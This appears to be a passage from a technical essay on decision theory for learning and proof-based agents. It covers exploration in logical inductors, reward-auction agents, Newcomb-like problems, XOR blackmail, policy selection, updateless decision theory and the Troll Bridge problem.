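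The main guarantee concerns options with a known minimum payoff. Suppose that on each day t some option pays at least L_t if the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify the option and calculate L_t. In the long run, a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses earns an average reward at least as high as the average of L_t.

With the two bills, one hypothesis always recommends the 10 and promises 1. Its record is 0 however often the agent tests it, so it can promise more than the agent's estimate on only finitely many days. The agent's estimate must therefore be 1 from some day on. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, which requires taking the 10 on almost every day. A hypothesis can only promise a reward for the option it recommends, so it cannot lower the value of the other option as Garrabrant's rich trader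 did.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction every day. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. In one version, the ith hypothesis on the list also gets an allowance of 1/(n × i²) on day n.

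The following example has only two hypotheses. The first on the list recommends the 5 and promises 0.5, and the second recommends the 10 and promises 1. Ties go to the first.

| Day | Bid for taking the 5 | Bid for taking the 10 | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 10 | 1.0 |
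| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.0 |

By day 5, the second hypothesis has saved enough of its allowance to win. It pays 0.52 and receives 1, so it can afford to bid 1 from then on, and the agent keeps taking the 10.

The allowance has the same form as density-zero exploration, with a weight for each hypothesis in place of p(X) and a factor that shrinks like 1/n. Each hypothesis receives an infinite amount over time, but the total daily allowance shrinks to zero. A BRIA also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

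Progress can be just as slow. If the hypothesis that recommends the 10 were tenth on the list, its allowance would take about 3 × 10^21 days to reach 0.5.

The promises let a BRIA compare hypotheses fairly without testing them at random. Suppose an agent instead compared the average rewards of two rules. The first rule takes the best option, and the second takes the worst option worth more than 0.5, if there is one. If the agent happened to test the first rule on days offering 0.2 and 0.4, and the second on days offering 0.6 and 0.9, their averages would be 0.4 and 0.6, and the worse rule would look better. A BRIA compares each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that day, so an accurate hypothesis is not penalized for being tested on bad days.

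A BRIA is not protected against traps. Oesterheld and colleagues consider only the current day's reward and ignore how a choice affects later days. A hypothesis that recommends a fatal action and promises a reward of 1 can therefore win an auction, and the agent will take the action before there is any record of the hypothesis's error.

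## Why exploration misleads an agent whose choice is predicted, and proposed repairs

In the problems so far, an action had the same result whatever made the agent take it. This stops being true when somebody predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction. A random trial then shows the result of an action that nobody predicted, which can be very different from the result of the same action when somebody has predicted it.

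*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers let it choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style of driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. The careful days look better because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys, and this is the right answer for a car whose style nobody can predict. But the makers then sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully. People learn to predict that these cars will give way and start cutting them off, so journeys take much longer than in the trial and some of the safety benefit disappears.

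### Newcomb's problem

The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

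Evidential and causal decision theory usually recommend different choices here. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected amount is $990,000 conditional on one-boxing and $11,000 conditional on two-boxing, so evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box and taking both boxes always adds $1,000.

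What an exploring agent learns depends on how much the predictor knows. If the predictor foresees even exploratory choices, the opaque box is full whenever the agent takes it alone and empty whenever the agent takes both, so the agent learns to one-box. But if the predictor knows only how likely the agent is to one-box, the contents of the box don't depend on which action the agent happens to explore. The agent then finds that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and learns to two-box.

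### A reward for predictably taking the 5

Garrabrant demonstrates the problem with a new version of the choice between 5 and 10. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent's utility is

U_n = A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5).

The agent gets the amount it takes, plus a reward of up to 100 that grows with the predicted probability that it takes the 5. The prediction comes from the agent's own logical inductor, so the predictor has no more information about the choice than the agent does. The table covers the case where the prediction is accurate.

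| Predicted probability of the 5 | Utility from taking the 5 | Utility from taking the 10 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 85 | 81.25 |
| 0.50 | 55 | 60 | 57.50 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 35 | 33.75 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |

Taking the 10 yields 5 more in every row. The agent can look up the prediction before it acts, and the inductor can't predict which days the agent will explore on, so the prediction is about the same whichever action the agent tries.

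Suppose the agent explores with ε = 0.01 and at first takes the 5 almost every day, for a utility of 104. About once in a hundred days it explores the 10 and gets 109. Traders that bet on the 10 being worth more make money on those days, and the agent soon estimates a higher utility for the 10. Once it takes the 10 by choice, other traders adjust to the change, and the price of "A_n = 5" falls from 99 cents to 1 cent. The agent now gets 11 on most days. When it explores the 5 it gets 6, which seems to confirm that the 10 is better.

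If the agent takes the 5 with probability p, and the prediction matches, its average utility is

5p + 10(1 − p) + 100p = 10 + 95p.

The agent should therefore make p as large as possible, but its trials lead it to make p as small as the exploration step allows. It gets about 11 a day when it could get about 104.

The agent stuck on the $5 in the original problem had a false belief that a single trial would have exposed. Here the agent correctly believes that, on any given day, it would get 5 more by taking the 10. More exploration only improves its estimate of this difference, but it needs to know how the prediction would change if it took the 5 as a rule.

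An agent that cared about later days might do better, because taking the 5 today could raise tomorrow's prediction. Each percentage point adds 1 to utility, so taking the 5 increases total utility if it raises later predictions by more than 5 points in total. But Garrabrant's agent maximizes only U_n, the utility of the present day. Even an agent that cared about later days would not have this reason to take the 5 if it expected no more problems of this kind.

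### The prisoner's dilemma against an imitator

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma if the opponent has about as much computing power as the agent and tries to copy its choice. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Against a good imitator, an agent that reliably cooperates gets 3 and one that reliably defects gets 1.

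Suppose the agent starts out cooperating 99 per cent of the time, and the imitator does the same. Cooperating yields 2.97 on average. When the agent explores defection, the imitator doesn't predict it and still cooperates 99 per cent of the time, so defecting yields 3.97. The agent learns to defect, the imitator learns to expect this, and both end up cooperating only 1 per cent of the time. Cooperating then yields 0.03 and defecting yields 1.03. The agent gained 1 from each defection, but its average payoff has fallen by nearly 2 a round.

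Garrabrant traces the problem to the two ways an exploring agent can come to take an action. Either the comparison favours the action or the exploration step fires. The two ways may take different amounts of computing time, and other agents may find one much easier to predict than the other.

### Causal and evidential agents built on logical inductors

Since causal decision theory recommends two-boxing anyway, one might blame the failure on the way the agent calculates its expectations. Demski compares two agents designed to follow the two theories. Both explore on day n if a sentence S_n is true, where S_n states that its own price is below ε:

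S_n ↔ P_n(S_n) < ε.

When they explore, they take the action they least expect to take while exploring. With k possible actions, each action's long-run frequency is then at least ε/k. On other days, the agents take the action with the highest expectation, which they calculate as follows:

- evidential agent: E_n[U_n | A_n = a]
- causal agent: E_n[U_n | A_n = a and S_n]

The causal agent judges an action only by what happens when it explores that action, as doctors judge a drug by a randomized trial. This should remove any correlation between its deliberate choices and the rest of the world, a correlation that an agent following causal decision theory should ignore. We would therefore expect the evidential agent to one-box and the causal agent to two-box.

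Demski proves that the evidential agent learns to two-box if the predictor is the agent's own inductor. In his version, a full opaque box is worth 10, the predictor fills it with probability P_n(one-box), and one-boxing means giving up 1. One-boxing is then worth 10 × P_n(one-box) − 1 on average, and two-boxing is worth 10 × P_n(one-box). The agent already knows P_n(one-box), and the predictor has no other information about the choice, so the agent learns nothing more about the box from its own action.

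The causal agent has trouble with XOR Blackmail, a problem in which causal decision theory is supposed to do better than evidential decision theory. A disaster that costs the agent 2 happens on 1 per cent of days. A blackmailer can predict both the disaster and the agent, and sends a letter demanding 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster will happen, or the agent will pay when it gets the letter. ("XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two".)

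Paying does not prevent the disaster and only changes when letters arrive. An agent that always refuses gets letters only on disaster days and loses an average of 0.02 a day. An agent that always pays gets letters only on the other 99 per cent of days, so it loses an average of 0.99 a day in payments plus 0.02 from disasters.

The causal agent looks at the days when it received a letter and explored. It lost 1 whenever it paid, with no disaster, and 2 whenever it refused, because the disaster happened. Demski concludes that the agent learns to pay. Randomizing doesn't break the correlation between paying and avoiding the disaster, because the blackmailer foresees how the agent will randomize.

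Demski claims, without a full proof, that both agents one-box and pay the blackmailer if the predictor is perfect, and that both two-box and refuse to pay if it is fallible. An agent that learns about causes by experiment will treat anything that foresees its experiments as an effect of its actions.

Demski later found that the exploration step can change the result in XOR Blackmail. Suppose disasters are much rarer than exploration, and the agent explores by taking a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. If it often paid, almost every letter would arrive because it was going to pay. A letter would therefore make it almost certain that it would pay, so the exploration step would make it refuse. The blackmailer foresees the refusal and usually sends no letter. The agent rarely pays, which is the right result, but it refuses because being too sure that it will pay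 triggers exploration.

The same mechanism hurts the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the large box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it there. Each time the agent sees a full box, it one-boxes and becomes more confident that it will do so in this situation. When that confidence gets too high, the exploration step would make it two-box. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. Demski concludes that the agent sees a full box only finitely many times and then always finds it empty.

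The two agents' expectations always agree about actions they take only when exploring, since all the evidence about those actions comes from exploration. Their expectations about an agent's usual action can differ only if that action has a different result when the agent explores. Demski calls a decision problem fair if exploration makes no such difference and agents with the same long-run action probabilities can expect the same long-run utilities. Troll Bridge, the subject of the next section, is not fair in this sense.

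For a narrower class of fair problems, Demski conjectures that the two agents can settle on the same behaviours. He proves that they do when utility depends only on the action and no two actions have the same utility, as with the two bills. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), he returns to a broader argument that the two theories coincide. He says the hardest assumption to accept is that the agent's randomization works as intended.

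### Reinforcement learners in Newcomb-like environments

These difficulties are not peculiar to logical inductors. Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards it receives. Their learners keep an estimate of the reward from each action in each situation, and favour actions with high estimates. When there is only one situation, a learner can update the estimate for the action it has just taken like this:

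new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward.

The learning rate α determines how much weight the learner gives the latest reward. In an ordinary environment, the reward depends on the situation and the action. Bell and colleagues let the reward also depend on the learner's policy, meaning the probability that it chooses each action.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not which action the learner will draw from it. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing always pays 5 more. The average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to one-box, for a reward of 10. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. An ordinary model of the environment covers that case, but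 they consider their version more realistic for AI systems, whose action probabilities may be easier to predict than their actions.

Their main result is about policies they call strongly ratifiable. Write q_π(a) for the expected reward from action a when the environment responds to policy π. The policy π is strongly ratifiable if

q_π(a) ≥ q_π(b) whenever π(a) > 0, for every action b.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, its policy can converge only to one that is strongly ratifiable. This means that once the environment has responded to the policy, the learner can't do better by switching to a different action. If another action were better, the learner would eventually estimate its value correctly and change its policy.

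In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to two-box, so a learner that explores forever can't converge to one-boxing. If it stops exploring, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, and the theorem requires only that these actions be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. A learner could therefore settle on one-boxing if its estimates happened to favor one-boxing when it stopped exploring.

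Strongly ratifiable policies are sometimes the best available. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is both the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable one. But a problem can have several strongly ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose two players follow the same policy and get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable, with expected payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

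A learner may also never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to changes in policy, but a learner may still fail to find it. An epsilon-greedy learner takes its current favourite action with probability 1 − ε, so it can't converge to even odds in Death in Damascus. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, and more to actions with higher estimates, so it can mix more evenly. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner tends to move away from the only strongly ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

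In their experiments, softmax learners often did converge. One experiment made Death in Damascus less symmetrical by giving the agent 5 instead of 0 if Death found it in Aleppo. The best policy is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In runs of 5,000 rounds, with at least 20,000 runs per setting, the learners reliably found this policy as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

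Another experiment used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy as the learner. A win scored 1 and a loss scored −10. In five runs with each kind of learner, neither kind appeared to settle. The epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between actions, staying with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never converge, but have not proved it.

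Earlier work examines learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. Such a learner usually converges to the best policy it considers, because each policy's results reflect how others respond to it.

### Exploring predictably

In a 2017 forum post, *Predictable Exploration*, Demski proposed a similar change for agents built on logical inductors. Unforeseen trials can mislead the agent, so it could make its trials predictable. For example, it could try the 5 every hundredth day. The predictor would then expect the 5 on those days, and the agent would get 105 instead of 6.

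The problem with this simple version is that the agent's own inductor also predicts the trial. If it predicts with certainty that the agent will explore the 5 today, the price of "A_n = 10" is close to 0, and the conditional expectation for the 10 is as unreliable as it would be without exploration. On the days between trials, the expectation for the 5 is unreliable for the same reason.

Predictable trials also work badly against opponents who exploit them. In a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who knows that the agent will cooperate can defect. The agent would find that cooperating predictably gets it nothing and learn to defect.

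Demski's answer to exploitation is to explore policies rather than actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy can be a rule that turns the predicted probability of the opponent cooperating into a probability of cooperating oneself. One such policy, called NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. With the payoffs used above, an opponent that cooperates with probability q against NicerBot gets an average of

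1 + 3(q + ε) − q = 1 + 2q + 3ε,

as long as q + ε is at most 1. The opponent therefore gains by cooperating more. If the agent occasionally becomes NicerBot and the opponent can see this, the opponent should cooperate. The agent learns that being NicerBot pays, and starts doing it on ordinary days too.

When two NicerBots meet, the extra ε makes each cooperate a little more often than it expects the other to, so the only stable outcome is for both to cooperate all the time. Two exact imitators could remain at any level of cooperation, including none.

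But Garrabrant points out in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. If ε is 0.05, NicerBot always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time. That opponent averages 3.05, while one that always cooperates gets 3. Garrabrant suggests giving each player a random sample of what the other will do, along with the other's prediction of that player's choice, and so on. A program that copies the sampled choice cooperates with itself, and never cooperates more often than its opponent does. According to a comment on the post, real agents would have to produce these predictions themselves, and would probably need something like FairBot's proofs to trust each other to use the scheme.

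Some opponents would also defect against NicerBot. Demski's causal and evidential agents would do so because NicerBot, like the imitator, responds to a prediction, so their unforeseen defections would look profitable. A more sophisticated opponent might defect to teach the agent a more generous policy. For example, it might cooperate 40 per cent of the time if the agent cooperates 90 per cent of the time, and never otherwise. The opponent would then get 3.3 and the agent 1.3. Since mutual defection gives the agent only 1, it might learn to accept. Demski sets this problem aside and settles for partial progress.

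### Choosing a policy early

The remaining difficulty is to make a trial predictable to others but not to the inductor that learns from it. Demski's solution is to use the same inductor at two stages. The agent chooses its policy using the prices from an early day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. It then runs the inductor to day n and lets the policy decide how to use the later prices. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, his follow-up from later in 2017, develops this idea. In outline, the agent is:

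```
A_n:
    run the inductor to day f(n)
    if P_f(n) gives some policy a probability below ε, choose that policy
    otherwise, choose the policy with the highest expected utility
        according to the prices on day f(n)
    run the inductor to day n
    return the action that the chosen policy assigns to P_n
```

The early inductor can't predict which policy the agent will explore, so its expectations about every policy remain well founded. But anyone who can run the inductor to day n can also work out what happened on day f(n), and therefore which policy the agent has chosen.

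In Garrabrant's example, the agent could consider the policies "always take the 5" and "always take the 10". When it tries the first, the predictor sees this and the agent gets about 105, whereas the second gets it about 10. It therefore learns to take the 5, and its average utility is about 104 when ε is 0.01.

The agent also refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail, because it chooses its policy before it knows whether a letter will arrive. At that point, the average loss is 0.02 if its policy is to refuse and 1.01 if its policy is to pay.

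Early choice matters most in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can calculate its prediction. An agent that does this before choosing treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can learn this general tendency, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to calculate the choice does best by choosing to one-box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure of one-boxing, the agent can choose a policy that one-boxes slightly more than 95 per cent of the time and takes both boxes the rest of the time.

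A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains why agents that reason by proof can't easily copy this method. Such an agent would have to choose early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have proved that the predictor makes no mistakes. Versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length probably rule out any such moment. A logical inductor doesn't need this proof, because it can learn from experience to trust a predictor that uses stronger axioms.

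*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) also sought a way to explore predictably in Agent Simulates Predictor. Its author later added a note that the article has major flaws.

### How early is early enough

Demski's method depends heavily on the choice of f(n). An agent that chooses its policy too late already knows the prediction or has seen the letter, while one that chooses too early relies on an inductor that has learned very little. If f(n) is log₂ n, for example, an agent on day one million would choose its policy using prices from about day 20, which could be wildly wrong.

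Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to choose f(n). The agent could use more stages, with an early inductor deciding how a later one chooses a policy. But the designer would still have to decide which stage is the first reliable enough to make a choice.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) describes a further problem that arises when two agents both use the method. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly commits to going straight before the other decides can force the other to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both commit to going straight, they crash. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing a single action, and agents racing to commit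 have less time to do it.

Martín Soto makes a related argument in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. If an agent lets its action depend on what it learns later, it can respond well to other agents, but they may be able to exploit that dependence. Any rule for how much dependence to allow has to rely on the agent's early beliefs, and agents with different early beliefs may choose policies that clash.

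Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of this family of decision theories, replied that such an agent has no reason to avoid information. It can learn anything, as long as it reacts as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but said that the earlier self still has to decide which information the action should depend on before learning whether that dependence is a good idea. This description of the difficulty seems right to me, because being willing to learn doesn't improve the agent's early beliefs.

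### A bit that the predictor does not know

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor foresees every exploratory action. On day n the agent learns a random bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor has far more computing power than the agent but doesn't learn the bit until much later. It can, however, work out exactly what the agent would do for either value. Writing Q_n for the predictor's probabilities, and again leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's utility is

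U_n = A_n + 100 × b_n × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0).

The agent always gets the amount it takes. It gets another 100 if, and only if, the bit is 1 and the predictor is sure that the agent would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The table compares the four possible policies without exploration.

| Action if the bit is 0 | Action if the bit is 1 | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
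|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

The best policy is to take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1, but an exploring agent learns to take the 10 in both cases. When the bit is 0, trying the 5 costs the agent 5 and brings no reward that day. When the bit is 1, trying the 5 also costs it 5 and doesn't change the reward, which depends on what the agent would have done if the bit were 0. Better predictions of its exploration don't help, because a policy of taking the 5 when the bit is 0 is rewarded only on days when the bit is 1.

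The agent may understand this. Before learning the bit, it would want to commit to taking the 5 if the bit is 0. Once it sees a 0, it no longer has a reason to keep to the plan. Garrabrant considers this a serious defect, because such an agent would prefer to replace its decision theory. He compares the problem to keeping a secret. People with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer certain questions, even though this does them some social harm, so that a refusal gives nothing away when they do have a secret.

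Updateless decision theory handles the problem by choosing a policy using the beliefs the agent had before it saw the bit. With ordinary probabilities, the agent can go back to its prior and compare the averages in the table. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its prices change as it computes, but not by updating a fixed set of initial beliefs. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to supply one. It failed because it made the agent updateless about which logical theory is true, rather than about the results of computations, as the problem required.

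Demski's early choice of policy can serve as a prior if the early inductor hasn't yet learned the bit. The harder case is a bit that the agent could calculate, such as whether a certain digit of π is even. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. Before anyone knows the digit, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average. Demski's agent learns to pay if calculating the digit is too hard for the inductor on day f(n). If the digit is easy to calculate, the early inductor has already learned that it is odd, so the agent refuses to pay.

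## Troll Bridge: an environment that punishes exploration

In the decision problem Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The outcome therefore depends on why the agent acts, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to what the agent is likely to do. Demski introduces the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits the results to Eisenstat. The introduction covers agents that learn and agents that reason by proof, with a different bad reason for each.

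### Crossing by choice and crossing by exploration

For a learning agent, the bad reason is the exploration step. The version in *Musings on Exploration* gives the agent a utility of 0.5 for staying put and 1 for crossing, but 0 if it crosses because of the exploration step.

Suppose the agent crosses by choice on a share q of all days and by exploration on a share e. The average result of crossing is then

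(q × 1 + e × 0) / (q + e) = q / (q + e).

This is above 0.5 only if q is greater than e. The agent in the table explores at random on 10 per cent of days, when it tosses a coin to decide whether to cross, so e is 0.05.

| Share of days crossing by choice (q) | Average result of crossing | Better option on this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | staying |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | staying |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | neither |
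| 0.10 | 0.67 | crossing |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | crossing |

An agent that has crossed only by exploring is in the first row. It expects 0 from crossing, so it never crosses by choice, and q stays at 0. An agent in the last row expects 0.95 from crossing, so it keeps crossing. Both patterns are self-sustaining, but the first agent averages 0.475 a day and the second 0.925.

The good outcome is even more secure if the agent explores an action only when it is too sure that it won't take that action, as Garrabrant's programs do. An agent that usually crosses is never too sure that it won't cross, so it explores only by staying, and the troll never blows up the bridge.

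The outcome depends on the agent's initial estimate of the value of crossing. If it expects 0.6, it crosses on the first day, gets 1 and keeps crossing. If it expects 0.4, it doesn't cross until an exploration step makes it, and then it gets 0. Trying the neglected action exposed the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, but here every trial seems to confirm it. The agent learns the true result of exploratory crossings and applies it to deliberate ones, which it never makes.

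### Whether the problem is fair

*Musings on Exploration* opposes exploration steps because some actions cannot be undone. It doesn't count Troll Bridge against them because, it claims, a similar troll could be designed for almost any method of exploring. If the agent randomizes, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent randomizes. If the agent adds a bonus for what it would learn by crossing, the troll can blow up the bridge when that bonus is above some threshold. An optimistic agent that also revisits neglected actions can fail too, if its initial estimate for crossing is low enough and the troll punishes the revisits. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll punished the thought of trying something unusual to see what happens.

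The post also claims that agents need something like randomized trials to find out what their actions cause. Such trials work only if an action's result doesn't depend on whether the action is part of a trial, and the troll makes it depend on that. The post's last premise is that we shouldn't demand good results from a method in an environment that violates one of the method's assumptions.

A troll that punishes randomizing does no harm to an agent that explores only for the value of information, so no single troll in the post defeats every method. The argument shows only that each method has some troll it can't handle, which is a reason not to reject exploration steps just because some troll defeats them.

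The post makes an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts on it. A commenter replied that this is still randomizing, so a troll could exploit it. The post's author answered that the troll needs crossing to have two separate causes, a belief that crossing is best and an exploration step, and that Thompson sampling doesn't separate them. But the author conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses without ranking crossing highest.

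Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, that crossing always gives 1 and that it always gives 0. If it assigns the first a probability of 0.3, it expects 0.3 from crossing and ranks staying higher. It still picks the first hypothesis on about three days in ten, and the first time it crosses, the explosion rules that hypothesis out. If it had started at 0.7, it would have ranked crossing higher, the first crossing would have succeeded, and it would have become certain that the bridge was safe. So Thompson sampling has the same two stable outcomes against this troll.

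Demski largely agrees that the learning version is unfair. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he proposes two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem: the agent must fail regardless of its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could have crossed safely. The learning version fails the first test, because a hopeful agent crosses. If the troll instead punished any crossing that wasn't justified by a record of successful crossings, every agent would fail. But no agent could ever build up such a record, so there would be nothing wrong with refusing to cross. Demski thinks only agents that reason logically face a problem that passes both tests.

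### The proof-based version

For an agent that reasons by proof, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its proof system, PA, is inconsistent. Here is a simplified version:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return −10
    if A() = cross, return 10
    otherwise, return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", cross
    otherwise, stay
```

Demski's agent compares all the utilities it can prove for each action. The agent here only looks for a proof that crossing gives 10, since staying always gives 0. Like Slepnev's 2010 agent, it has an implicit chicken rule: it would cross if PA proved that it would not. PA could prove that only if PA were inconsistent, so this troll also punishes crossing under the chicken rule, which is the counterpart of exploration.

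Let B be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent's code lets it cross only if PA proves that crossing gives 10. So PA proves this.
4. PA therefore proves that crossing gives −10 and that crossing gives 10. Both can't happen, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA can also check the proof that crossing gives 10 and see that the code makes the agent cross when it finds one. So PA proves that the agent crosses, and PA is inconsistent.
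6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if PA proves B, then B is true. They use only the two programs and basic facts about proofs, so PA can carry them out, and PA ⊢ □B → B.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ B.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing gives 10, since steps 4 and 5 would then produce a contradiction. The agent therefore stays and gets 0, although the troll would do nothing to a program that simply crossed.

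Demski applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, and a commenter named Stuart pointed out that this is not valid in general. The derivation above avoids the problem by dropping both suppositions before applying the theorem to the whole sentence B.

### The step that looks wrong

Eisenstat had already published a version of the example without a troll in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where he identifies the suspicious step. It corresponds to step 3 in the derivation above, which infers from the agent's crossing that its proof search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference runs from effect to cause. Someone asking what would happen if the agent crossed would normally hold the past fixed and consider only the effects of crossing, as causal decision theory does when it cuts the arrows leading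 into an action.

The step is still logically valid, because the code lets the agent cross only if the search succeeds. B is not a causal claim, and it is true of any agent that stays.

Eisenstat's proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system like PA can prove its own consistency. The proof adds to PA the assumption that the agent crosses safely. The new system can prove that PA is consistent, because otherwise the crossing would not be safe. It can also prove that PA already proves the safe crossing, which would mean that the assumption adds nothing to PA and the new system is consistent if PA is. The new system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that PA refutes the assumption that the agent crosses safely.

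Eisenstat was challenging Garrabrant's conjecture that short proofs show the real consequences of an action and longer ones may be spurious. Suppose the agent searches only proofs up to length n. The proof that crossing is bad has a length proportional to log n. Any proof that crossing gives 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and cross. The shorter proof therefore supports the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed an improved conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

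Before he raised the problem with Löb's theorem, Stuart objected that the argument depends on a detail of the agent's code, because the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that the troll can also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent then concludes once more that crossing is bad.

### An agent that could take the risk

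A proof-based agent has some excuse for staying. It acts only on what it can prove, and it can't prove that PA is consistent. Demski accepts this and objects only to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. But an agent that weighs probabilities should be able to take a small risk. His next agent gives probability 0 to anything that PA refutes and follows these rules:

```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0, cross
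    if P(stay) = 0, stay
    otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility
        (stay if they are equal)
```

This time, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first line. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent believes the proof, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. The comparison can't have made it cross, so the first line must have, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that it does.

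If the agent thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an explosion, it would expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 from crossing. But it never makes this calculation, because it is certain of the explosion. It would still stay if the payoff from an explosion were −0.000001 instead of −10.

Demski claims that the argument also defeats an exploring agent built on a logical inductor, even though such an agent learns from experience. The agent might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross by choice again. He does not give the derivation for this case.

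### Whether the reasoning is at fault

Demski argues that the agent's only reason to avoid the bridge is its own argument against crossing. The troll acts only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and crossing counts as a bad idea only because the agent has proved that it is one. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

Some commenters think the agent is reasoning well. One restates the proof-based argument from the agent's point of view: if I crossed, I would have proved that crossing was safe, and so proved my own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would blow up. Another says that anyone who saw a program with this code start to cross should conclude that PA is inconsistent, so the agent is right about what kind of agent it is.

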